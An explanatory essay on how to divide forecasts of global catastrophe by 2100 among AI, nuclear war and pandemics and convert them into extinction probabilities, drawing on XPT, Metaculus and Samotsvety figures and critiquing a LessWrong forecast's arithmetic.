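# Splitting an existential-risk forecast among AI, nuclear war and biological risk, and converting catastrophe totals into extinction probabilities

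## The outcomes forecast and the terms of the calculation

Researchers often express threats to humanity as the probability that an event will kill a given share of the world's population before a given date, usually 2100. The causes they forecast most often are artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, and natural or engineered pandemics.

Suppose a forecast gives a 9% chance that at least a tenth of humanity will die within some five-year period before 2100. This implies only that the chance of human extinction in such a period is at most 9%. It would be close to zero if the whole 9% came from pandemics that kill one person in eight and then end, and 9% if it all came from an event that leaves nobody alive. To narrow this range, the reader has to split the 9% among its causes and estimate, for each cause, how often such a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone.

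### Two sources of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Over four stages, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast these risks, and teams exchanged written arguments. Existential risk is a field with "slow accuracy feedback" (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*), so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded participants for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

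A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The label comes from the Good Judgement Project, which asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and gave each a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Some participants did well whatever the subject and beat professional intelligence analysts. They were less successful on questions more than twelve months ahead, according to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published probability claims about threats to humanity.

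A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the cause in question, so the group's membership changes with the question. For AI catastrophe, it consisted of the 30 AI experts among the tournament's 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that domain experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on 38 short-range XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025.

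Metaculus is a website where users enter probabilities for questions about the future and can revise them later. The site combines these forecasts into a running community prediction. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* covers catastrophe and near-extinction by cause, and separate questions cover extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that superforecasters gave a median probability of 9% for catastrophe from all causes by 2100 and 1% for extinction. Domain experts gave 20% and 6%. Extinction is about a ninth of catastrophe in the superforecasters' figures and nearly a third in the experts', so a conversion rate from one set of forecasters can't be applied to another.

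### Four outcomes

Writers have never agreed on how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites two proposals. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population. In a population of eight billion, that is 800 million deaths, eighty times the first proposal's figure. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

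The XPT and Metaculus both use the higher line. The table below sets out the four outcomes that matter for the calculation.

| Outcome | Threshold | Survivors, from a population of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | At least 10% of humans die within five years | At most 7.2 billion |
| Near-extinction | A catastrophe after which the population has fallen by at least 95% within 25 years | At most 400 million |
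| Extinction | No humans left (in the XPT, fewer than 5,000) | None, or fewer than 5,000 |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential | Anywhere from none to all |

Forecasts that share a label can define it slightly differently. The XPT counted deaths, whereas Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) concerns the net fall in population. Births over five years offset some deaths, so a slow catastrophe that killed just over a tenth of humanity could meet the XPT's threshold but not Metaculus'. Definitions of extinction also vary. The XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors appears in a Metaculus question on AI by the user lbiii (2024), but other questions on the site require that nobody survive.

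The distance between near-extinction and extinction is easy to underrate, because 95% sounds so close to 100%. Four hundred million people is more than the present population of the United States. To get from eight billion to 400 million the population has to shrink by a factor of 20; to get from there to 5,000 it has to shrink by a further factor of 80,000. Forecasters treat the outcomes as very different events. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave 1% to extinction on a question by jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and 33% to a population fall of 10%. (About 1,800 people had forecast on the extinction question and about 400 on the other, so the two figures come from different crowds.)

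Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the four terms. Bostrom's definition, which ÓhÉigeartaigh gives, covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable future development. A permanent collapse would count, and so would a lasting dystopia with billions of people alive. A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute set numerical thresholds for collapse. Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, describes the study's outcome as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

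The breadth of the term "existential catastrophe" matters when people compare headline figures. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, which is about seventeen times the XPT superforecasters' 1%. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, prints the two numbers in one table but warns that they are not directly comparable, because Ord's outcome is strictly broader and his deadline is 2120. Beard and colleagues found that estimates across the literature also differ in the outcome they cover. Some concern extinction, some concern a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some leave the severity unstated.

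### The chain from catastrophe to extinction

Take one cause, say nuclear war, and one deadline, say 2100. Write C for the probability that this cause produces a catastrophe by the deadline, N for the probability that it produces near-extinction, and E for the probability that it produces extinction. A population that falls to zero through a catastrophe must pass the 95% mark on the way, and near-extinction by definition includes a catastrophe. Each outcome is therefore a special case of the milder one, and a special case cannot be more probable than the general case:

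E ≤ N ≤ C

The steps between the three are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the supposition that another has happened. In general one finds it by dividing the probability that both events happen by the probability of the event supposed. Near-extinction never happens without a catastrophe, so "both happen" is simply N, and the chance of near-extinction given a catastrophe is N/C. In the same way the chance of extinction given near-extinction is E/N. Multiplying the steps together gives

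E = C × (N/C) × (E/N)

This is trivial algebra, since C and N cancel, but it lets a forecaster consider each factor separately and use different evidence for each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cause has a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2100, that one in five such catastrophes would go on to near-extinction, and that one in twenty near-extinctions would end in extinction. Then N is 10% × 20% = 2%, and E is 2% × 5% = 0.1%. A second forecaster who agreed on C and N but put the last factor at 50% would get an E of 1%, ten times higher.

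The near-extinction share of a cause is N/C, here 20%, and the last-step share is E/N, here 5%. Their product is the extinction share, E/C, here 1%, so one in a hundred of the catastrophes this cause might bring about would end humanity. The cause share is the fraction of the total probability of catastrophe that belongs to one cause. A cause can have a large cause share and a tiny extinction share, or the reverse.

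Some published forecasts are already conditional. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more, and the forecast probability is N/C for AI. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* comes close to the last-step share, but it covers all causes and has a 20-year limit. The XPT forecasts by cause cover only catastrophe and extinction, so one can calculate E/C from them, but not which of the two steps makes it high or low.

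The XPT question on AI was whether it would cause extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by a given date. The question did not explicitly require that a tenth of humanity die within any five years, but either outcome by 2100 still implies such a catastrophe by then. If at least 90% of people survived every five-year period, about a fifth of humanity would still be alive after the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The deadline can make E/C somewhat lower than the share of catastrophes that would eventually lead to extinction. For example, a catastrophe in 2095 that led to extinction in 2110 would add to C but not to E in forecasts for 2100.

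### Medians do not multiply

Surveys seldom publish each person's forecasts. They publish the median, which is the middle value when the answers are ranked. A few extreme answers hardly move it, which is useful when one participant may say 0.0001% and another 50%. But multiplying the medians for each step in a chain of events does not necessarily give the median for the whole chain. Beard and colleagues give the example of a group asked for the probability of superintelligent AI and for the probability that such an AI would lead to extinction. The product of the two medians can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction by that route.

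Three invented forecasters are enough to show how:

| Forecaster | C | E/C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Second | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 1% |

The formula holds in every row except the last, where 10% × 20% gives 2%, twice the median for extinction. Someone who saw only the medians for C and E would divide 1% by 10% and report an extinction share of 10%, although the middle forecaster's share is 20%. Nobody in the group holds the view the medians appear to describe. An extinction share calculated from published medians is therefore a rough indication of what a group believes, and a twofold gap between two such shares may not reflect a real difference.

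### Why nobody can count extinctions

For many hazards, a forecaster can start by counting past events, such as the houses that burned down last year. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Beard and colleagues discuss the "anthropic shadow", which means that observers cannot find in their past an event that would have prevented them from existing, however probable it was. A count can also mislead simply because an event is rare. In an example they use, an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.004 probability of striking the Earth each year. There is about a 67% chance that a hundred years of records would contain no strike, in which case a naive count would put the annual probability at zero.

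Extinctions of other species are a poor guide to the risk of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, but humans live across a very wide range of environments and can study a threat and respond to it. The long survival of the genus *Homo* does provide some evidence about natural risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to estimate that the chance of extinction from threats unrelated to human activity is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. There is no comparable record for AI or engineered pathogens, and the record for nuclear weapons covers only about eighty years.

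The remaining options are to build the probability up from parts or to ask people for it. Beard and colleagues describe the first as a chain of precipitating events, each with a conditional probability, as in the formula above. They also report that two sets of researchers used this method to estimate the risk that experiments making influenza viruses more dangerous would cause a global pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Writing a risk as a product shows where people disagree, but it does not supply the inputs.

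Asking people for their judgement is more common. In the review, 45% of the sources, including every source that dealt with AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. There were models of how a pandemic or nuclear war might begin or spread, which can inform C and perhaps N/C, but for AI all three factors were matters of judgement.

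## Dividing the total risk among causes

A forecaster can estimate C, the probability of catastrophe, for a single cause in two ways. The top-down method multiplies a forecast for all causes together by the cause share. The bottom-up method starts with a separate forecast for each cause and combines them into a total. The two methods would give the same answer if the forecasts were consistent, but with real forecasts they rarely do.

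### From the total to its parts

On Metaculus, as of June 2026, 413 forecasters together gave a 35% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Seven companion questions suppose that such a catastrophe happens and concern what will have caused it. Write T for the total probability. For each cause,

C = T × cause share

Metaculus users put AI's share at 25% in June 2026, so C for AI is 35% × 25%, or 8.75%. Their latest share for nuclear war, from 2025, is 22%, which gives a C of 7.7%.

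The total and each cause's share both change over time. In about October 2024, the total on Metaculus was 30% and AI's share was 37%, which made C for AI 11.1%. By June 2026 the total had risen and C for AI had fallen. Nuclear war's share on Metaculus fell from 26% in 2024 to 22% later, which almost exactly offset the rise in the total, so C for nuclear war only went from 7.8% to 7.7%.

The spread among forecasters matters more than these shifts. In August 2025 Metaculus showed a range of 10% to 60% around the total of 35%, and a range of 13% to 54% around AI's share, which was then 28%. Someone at the bottom of both ranges would give AI a C of 1.3%, and someone at the top of both would give it 32%.

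The seven shares also fail to add up. The table lists the latest value for each.

| Cause | Share | Forecasters | Date | Share scaled to 100% | C, from a total of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 468 | June 2026 | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| Biotechnology or engineered organisms | 23% | 222 | July 2025 | 20.6% | 7.2% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 | 2025 | 19.7% | 6.9% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 33 | October 2025 | 18.5% | 6.5% |
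| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 | October 2025 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 | October 2025 | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 182 | October 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Sum | 111.6% | | | 100% | 35% |

If every catastrophe has exactly one cause, the shares must sum to 100%. Multiplying each unscaled share by the 35% total and adding the results gives 39%, which is four percentage points too high. In an older, undated compilation of the same seven questions, the shares summed to 105% without engineered organisms and 132% with them.

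The usual correction is to normalise the shares by dividing each one by their sum. For AI that gives 25 / 111.6, or 22.4%. This keeps the ratios between causes, which assumes that forecasters overstated every share by the same proportion. AI loses 2.6 points, while nanotechnology, which had 2% on Metaculus, loses 0.2. Nothing in the data supports that assumption over the alternatives. Only 33 people answered the question on other risks, so one could reasonably distrust that share most and subtract the whole excess from it. "Other risks" would then drop to 9%, AI would keep its 25%, and C for AI would stay at 8.75% instead of falling to 7.8%. That difference of about one point is small compared with the range of 1.3% to 32%.

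The skew of the answers suggests that the excess is not an artefact of using medians. If the same people answered all seven questions and each person's shares added up to 100%, the means would add up to 100% too. The medians would probably add up to less, because a few high answers pull a mean above the median. (In 2024 the median for nuclear war was 26% and the mean 30.3%.) Self-selection may account for some of the excess, since forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who worry about engineered pathogens may be more likely to answer the question about them. Some forecasters may also have had overlapping causes in mind, or several catastrophes in one century.

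### From the parts to a total

For the bottom-up route, suppose first that the causes are independent, so that learning whether one has produced a catastrophe wouldn't change the probability of the others. The chance of escaping a given cause is 1 − C, and the chance of escaping all of them is the product of these terms. The total is whatever remains:

T = 1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)(1 − C₃)… = 1 − ∏(1 − Cᵢ)

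In the XPT, the median superforecaster put nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The same group's medians were 2.13% for AI, 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones. The four medians add up to 7.93%, while the formula gives 7.73%. The plain sum is slightly too high because it counts a century with two catastrophes twice. Both totals are below the 9% that the group gave to all causes together.

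The plain sum becomes seriously misleading when the probabilities are larger. In 2024 seven members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that each of sixteen calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They gave war 23%, natural pandemics 22%, "the unexpected" 21%, a third world war 12% and AI 10%, with smaller numbers for the rest. The whole list sums to about 98%, which means that the expected number of these calamities is about 0.98. The chance that at least one happens is much lower. Without the third world war, which is already counted under war, the sum is 86%, while the formula for independent causes gives a 61% chance of at least one. None of these probabilities can serve as a value of C, because a million deaths is only about one eight-hundredth of the catastrophe threshold.

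Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one. For any two causes, the chance that at least one produces a catastrophe is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, the last term is P(A) × P(B). A cause that raises both risks makes it larger. Two comments printed with the Samotsvety list give numbers for an example, and both start from a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, within ten years. One puts the chance of a war that kills more than a million people at about 60% if superintelligence arrives and about 25% if it doesn't, or 39% overall. The other puts the chance of a million deaths due to AI at 70% and 20%, or 40% overall. If superintelligence is the only link between the two outcomes, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 19.8%, against 15.6% under independence, and the chance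 of at least one is 59% rather than 63%. The real overlap is larger, since the second comment counts deaths in AI-powered wars as deaths due to AI.

However strongly the causes are linked, T cannot be lower than the largest single C or higher than the sum of the Cs. For the four XPT medians, these limits are 4% and 7.93%, so the total that assumes independence is close to the upper limit. For the same medians, the total is closer to 4% if something raises several risks at once, such as hostility between great powers. It is closer to the sum if one catastrophe makes others less likely, as when an event that kills everyone rules out every later catastrophe.

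Correlation changes T but not the individual values of C. Someone who wants only the extinction risk from AI can therefore use a direct forecast of AI catastrophe without calculating T. In the top-down method, by contrast, any error in T carries over to every C.

### The first catastrophe and any catastrophe

A nuclear war might kill a tenth of humanity in 2040 and an engineered pandemic another tenth in 2060. Both causes would then have produced a catastrophe by 2100, but only nuclear war would have produced the first one. The probabilities that each cause produces the first catastrophe add up to exactly T, because only one catastrophe can be first, but the probabilities that each cause produces any catastrophe by 2100 can add up to more than T.

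The choice matters when one cause tends to strike earlier than another. Suppose two independent causes each have a 20% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2100, and the first always strikes before the second if both strike. T is then 36%. The first cause has a 20% chance of producing the first catastrophe, and the second has a chance of 80% × 20%, or 16%. Their shares are therefore 56% and 44%, although they are equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Multiplying T by the second cause's share gives 16%, but the correct value of C is 20%.

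Counting only the first catastrophe probably raises AI's share of the total risk. On Metaculus' *If there is a biotechnological or bioengineered organism catastrophe this century* (2019), 38 forecasters gave a median date of March 2052. For AI, one of the Samotsvety forecasters cited a Metaculus estimate that half of catastrophes would come by 2035. Both dates are conditional on the catastrophe happening, and neither crowd was considering the other's question, so the seventeen-year gap only suggests that an AI catastrophe would come first.

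This distinction may explain part of the 111.6%. The titles on Metaculus refer to one catastrophe ("will it be due to"), which fits shares that sum to 100%. But a forecaster could read the AI question as asking whether AI will cause a catastrophe at some point, given that at least one occurs. If the seven causes are independent, keep the proportions in the table and give a 35% chance of at least one catastrophe, their C values must add up to about 41%. Dividing each by 35% gives shares that total 118%. So 111.6% is too high on the first reading but a little low on the second, and a forecaster who used the second reading should not normalise the shares.

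For extinction by 2100, the relevant C is the one for any catastrophe by that date, because a second catastrophe can kill people who survived the first.

### Unnamed causes and the unpacking effect

Any list of causes leaves something out, so a complete division needs a residual. One way to get it is to ask forecasters directly, which gave 20.6% for "other risks" on Metaculus in October 2025. The other is to subtract the named causes from 100%. The six in the table add up to 91%, which leaves 9%, less than half the direct estimate. Dropping the residual and normalising the six named causes to 100% would assign part of the risk from unnamed causes to AI, raising its share to 27.5% and its C to 9.6%.

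Forecasters find residual categories uncomfortable. Samotsvety ranked "the unexpected" third on its list, and one member found this funny after the group had tried so hard to catalogue everything that could go wrong. Another worried that probabilistic reasoning breaks down when the right category is missing. The 21% covers both true surprises and everything else the group left off the list, including famine and ecosystem collapse, which its members had thought of but not forecast. A residual is also hard to convert into an extinction probability, because it is hard to say how often a catastrophe would kill everyone without knowing what it is.

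The way people judge probabilities adds another difficulty. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Brenner and Koehler explain that the theory distinguishes an implicit disjunction, such as "natural causes", from an explicit one, which lists its components. Replacing the first with the second is called unpacking, and it usually raises the judged probability. For example, people think it more likely that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

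In the theory each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the evidence a person weighs for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe must come from AI, nuclear war or a pandemic, and that each has a support of 6 when named. A person judging AI's share compares it with "some other cause". The other two causes would have a combined support of 12 if named separately, but the vague label brings less to mind, so their support is only, say, 10. AI therefore gets 6/16, or 37.5%. If the same person judges nuclear war and pandemics in the same way, the three shares total 112.5%. Each share looks reasonable on its own, so the excess is noticeable only when someone adds them up.

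Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the list as a hint that the researcher considers its items likely. They asked participants to estimate what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. That digit could not be a hint, yet the estimates for the different digits still summed to more than 100%. The effect also persists among people with practical experience. In a later experiment, 32 men who had planned real searches judged a fictional missing-person case. Those who first considered five ways the person might have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it.

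A forecaster who sees engineered pathogens listed should raise the total only if they had forgotten about them, but one who had already counted them will probably raise it too. *Support Theory* also reports that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability. A survey that first listed ways people might contain a pandemic or step back from nuclear war should therefore get lower answers than one that listed only the dangers. The same work found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, which is a reason to ask in how many of a thousand similar centuries a catastrophe would occur.

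The shares total 111.6%, and the theory would predict a total above 100% when the seven questions are asked separately. But self-selection and overlap would also produce an excess, and the totals alone can't show which caused it.

### Catastrophes with two causes

If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, the deaths would belong under biological risk because a disease caused them, and under AI because the disease would not have existed without AI. Similarly, a nuclear war that began with an AI system's false warning would belong under both nuclear war and AI.

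Samotsvety counts an event with several causes under every heading that fits. In its example, a biological weapon that an AI invented and somebody used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and the war. The XPT's question on nuclear catastrophe used a "but-for" test, under which nuclear weapons were a cause of the deaths if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement in the preceding year. Deaths in a nuclear winter therefore counted, as did deaths in a nuclear war that an AI had started. The test establishes whether something was a cause, but it doesn't single out one cause when there are several. In the war started by an AI, both the AI and the warheads pass the test because the deaths would not have happened if either had been absent.

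The choice of rule can double AI's share even if the forecaster's expectations stay the same. Suppose that at most one catastrophe occurs before 2100. The forecaster's probabilities, again invented, are 2% for AI alone, 3% for nuclear war without AI, 2% for pathogens without AI, 1% for a pathogen that AI designed and 1% for a nuclear war that AI set off. The total, T, is 9%.

| Rule for mixed causes | AI | Nuclear | Biological | Sum | AI as a fraction of T |
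|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by what killed people | 2% | 4% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
| Count under AI | 4% | 3% | 2% | 9% | 44% |
| Split evenly | 3% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 9% | 33% |
| Count under both | 4% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 44% |

Counting mixed events under both causes shows how much risk involves AI, but it makes the causes sum to 11%. Normalising that row would give AI 4/11, or 36%, which is not the share of total risk that involves AI because the mixed events are counted twice in the denominator. It is better to list the mixed events separately and subtract them once, also because a mixed event may have a different extinction share from either of its causes.

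Forecasters have tried to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a pandemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then did so again under thirteen assumptions about what LLMs could do. The median expert forecast was 0.3% at first and 1.5% on the assumption that an LLM matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

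If we take that rise at face value, AI accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 points, so four in five such epidemics would not happen without it. But if we classified them by what killed people, we would count them all as biological.

AI's share of the risk also depends on policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By the same subtraction, AI's share would fall from about three quarters of the risk to a quarter. This is approximate, because screening would also stop some epidemics in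 which AI had no role.

The four-in-five figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is 8,000 times smaller than a catastrophe as defined here, and AI might account for a larger or smaller share of the largest epidemics. Second, a conditional forecast does not necessarily measure a causal effect. People may raise their forecast because success on the test would suggest rapid AI progress in general. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. If the conditional forecasts had reliably predicted what people would believe, later forecasts should have been near 1.5%.

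Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition had widened to include outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different, but there is no sign of a fivefold jump.

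The second survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with internet access alone and 5.2% of those who also had LLMs from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the LLM group. The LLMs may still have helped a little with intermediate steps, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

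After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast for an outbreak was 0.7% if a quarter of the novices with LLMs succeeded, against 5% of those without, and 1.3% if half succeeded. Forecasters gave 0.3% for a success rate of only 5%. Compared with that baseline, AI would account for a little over half of the outbreaks in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

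## A worked conversion from 95 percent dead to extinction

Metaculus' questions by cause end at near-extinction, so converting their forecasts into extinction probabilities requires an estimate of the last-step share, E/N. In September 2020 a forecaster supplied one in a thread on LessWrong, an internet forum where people often discuss risks from AI. The thread invited readers to spread their probability of an existential catastrophe over the years up to 2120. The eight forecasts posted by 26 September gave an average probability of 19.3% for a catastrophe before 2120, with the highest risk in 2040. At least two participants took their probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive, multiplied them by about 50% for the chance that it would turn out badly, and added little or nothing for other causes. The forecaster who estimated E/N instead started with a published total and its division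 among causes.

### From 9.2% to 7.4%

The published total came from Metaculus' 2019 results. *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019) used the site's forecasts to set out how likely and how severe each kind of catastrophe might be. Metaculus users gave near-extinction by 2100 a probability of 9.2%. AI accounted for 7.3 percentage points of that, leaving 1.9 points for all other causes.

The forecaster then assumed extinction probabilities of 6% for AI, 1% for nuclear war and 0.4% for biological risk, and assigned no probability to the remaining causes.

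| Cause | N (Metaculus, 2019) | E (assumed) | Last-step share, E/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.3% | 6% | 82% |
| All other causes | 1.9% | 1.4% | 74% |
| Sum | 9.2% | 7.4% | 80% |

Metaculus users produced the first column of numbers. One forecaster produced the second and warned readers not to treat the result as a Metaculus forecast. The forecaster knew that Metaculus users put the chance of extinction at only 2% on a separate question, but found this hard to reconcile with the 7% for AI and kept using the series.

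When a commenter asked for the reasoning, the forecaster compared two Metaculus probabilities. Users put the probability of AI killing more than 10% of humanity at 9.7%, and of it killing more than 95% at 7.5%. (The original post has 7.3% for the second figure, and the forecaster didn't explain the difference.) Since the probability fell so little between those thresholds, the forecaster expected it to fall only a little further by 100%, and settled on 6% for extinction, partly from an intuition about how AI risks "scale".

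The probabilities for nuclear war and biological risk dropped much more between the two thresholds, but the forecaster was unsure what this implied about extinction. There were good arguments that neither cause would kill everyone, but some of them were also reasons to doubt that either would kill 95% of people. The forecaster had not examined these arguments carefully and advised treating all the numbers with caution.

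The worry about those arguments is sound, and whether an argument affects N or E/N depends on the size of the surviving group. Suppose a region of a billion people would come through a nuclear war with enough food. More than 400 million people would then be alive, so the war would not reach near-extinction. This is a reason for a low N, and a crowd that knows about the region has already lowered N to reflect it. The region cannot also lower E/N, because near-extinction happens only if the region fails to survive. A refuge of 30 million people is too small to prevent near-extinction, but humanity is not extinct as long as the refuge lasts, so it lowers E/N and leaves N unchanged.

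The commenter also objected that the forecaster had called the result "existential risk" when it covered only extinction. The forecaster agreed, adding that AI might destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone, which Metaculus' population questions would miss. The 7.4% is therefore a lower limit on existential risk, the thread's topic. It also stops at 2100, while the thread's average of 19.3% runs to 2120.

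### Dates for each cause

Forecasts in the thread had to be curves over time, so the forecaster needed a spread of dates for each cause as well as a probability. The dates for AI came from a Metaculus question on when an AI catastrophe would occur, given that one occurs this century. For nuclear war, the forecaster used Metaculus' dates for a great-power war as a rough proxy. There was no such source for biological risk, so the forecaster drew a curve that reflects no particular view about timing.

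Each curve then had to be scaled to the probability of its cause. Write pᵢ for the probability that cause i leads to extinction by 2100, and Gᵢ(t) for the fraction of that probability that falls before year t. Gᵢ rises from 0 at the start to 1 in 2100. The probability of extinction from cause i before year t is pᵢ × Gᵢ(t), and if the causes are independent, the probability of extinction from any of them is

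F(t) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ × Gᵢ(t))

Suppose that half of the AI risk and 40% of the nuclear risk fall before 2050, and that biological risk is spread evenly from 2020 to 2100, so 37.5% of it falls before 2050. These fractions are invented for illustration. AI then contributes 6% × 50% = 3%, nuclear war 0.4% and biological risk 0.15%, which gives a combined 3.53% chance of extinction before 2050.

The borrowed dates are only a loose fit. The AI question asks about the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction could follow years later, so the AI curve probably runs early. This is less of a problem under the definition used by another participant in the thread, who dated an existential catastrophe to the moment when nobody could stop it any more, which could be well before the last death. The proxy for nuclear war is the next great-power war, but great powers can fight without using nuclear weapons,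 and a nuclear war can start between other countries. Even a perfect forecast of the next great-power war would not show which such war, if any, kills everyone. These problems don't affect the probabilities for 2100, because every Gᵢ equals 1 by then.

### The three risks combined

Adding the three assumed probabilities gives 7.4%. Treating them as independent gives

1 − (0.94 × 0.99 × 0.996) = 7.31%

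The right calculation depends on what the 6%, 1% and 0.4% mean. If each is the chance that a given cause will end humanity, the sum is correct, because only one cause can do so. If each is the chance that a cause would end humanity provided nothing else did so first, the second calculation is better. The Metaculus questions concern what a catastrophe will be "due to", which favours the sum.

The forecaster noted that treating the causes as independent "inflates the overall x-risk slightly" and that rescaling the curves would correct this. However, assuming independence gives a total 0.09 percentage points lower than the 7.4% sum. It would inflate the total only if the risks overlapped more than independent risks do. With complete overlap, the total would be 6%, the AI figure alone. The range from 6% to 7.4% is narrow because AI makes up 81% of the sum.

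### The ratio in the comments

The commenter calculated from the assumed numbers that AI was four or five times as likely to kill everyone (6%) as to kill at least 95% of people but not everyone (1.3%). For the other causes, the two outcomes were about equally likely, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

The figure for AI is right, but the even split can't be. Near-extinction from other causes has a probability of 9.2% − 7.3%, or 1.9%. If extinction accounts for 1.4 percentage points of that, only 0.5 are left for outcomes with survivors, so the other causes are nearly three times as likely to kill everyone as to leave a few per cent alive. An even split would need a Metaculus total of 10.2%. The actual total is exactly one point lower, so the error looks like a slip in subtraction. The forecaster's reply did not correct it.

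The slip made AI seem much more distinctive at the last step than it is under the forecaster's numbers. With an even split, the last-step share would be about 50% for the other causes and 82% for AI, but the correct figure for the other causes is 74%. If AI's near-extinction probability was 7.5%, as in the reply, and the total stayed at 9.2%, AI's last-step share would be 80%, slightly below the 82% for the other causes.

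The commenter then tentatively suggested that, compared with other risks, AI may be the most likely to wipe out humanity relative to its chance of causing "major carnage". If major carnage means the death of a tenth of humanity, this ratio is the extinction share, E/C. For AI, the forecaster's numbers give 6 / 9.7, or 62%. The forecast agrees with this opinion, as the commenter thought, but the forecaster had chosen the 6% partly because so many AI catastrophes already reached 95% dead, so the agreement adds no evidence about the step from there to extinction.

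### Whether nuclear extinction could be as high as 1%

Every extinction is also a near-extinction, so the assumed 1% extinction probability for nuclear war is possible only if its near-extinction probability was at least 1%. Nuclear war and biological risk together made up the 1.9%, and biological risk had to account for at least 0.4%, which leaves at most 1.5% for nuclear war. The assumptions are therefore consistent only if nuclear war accounted for between 53% and 79% of all near-extinction risk outside AI.

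If the chance of a nuclear near-extinction is 1.5%, the upper limit, the forecaster's 1% chance of nuclear extinction implies that two-thirds of near-extinctions leave nobody alive. At the lower limit of 1%, all of them would. That is a bold position, since the forecaster had just said there were good arguments against nuclear war causing extinction.
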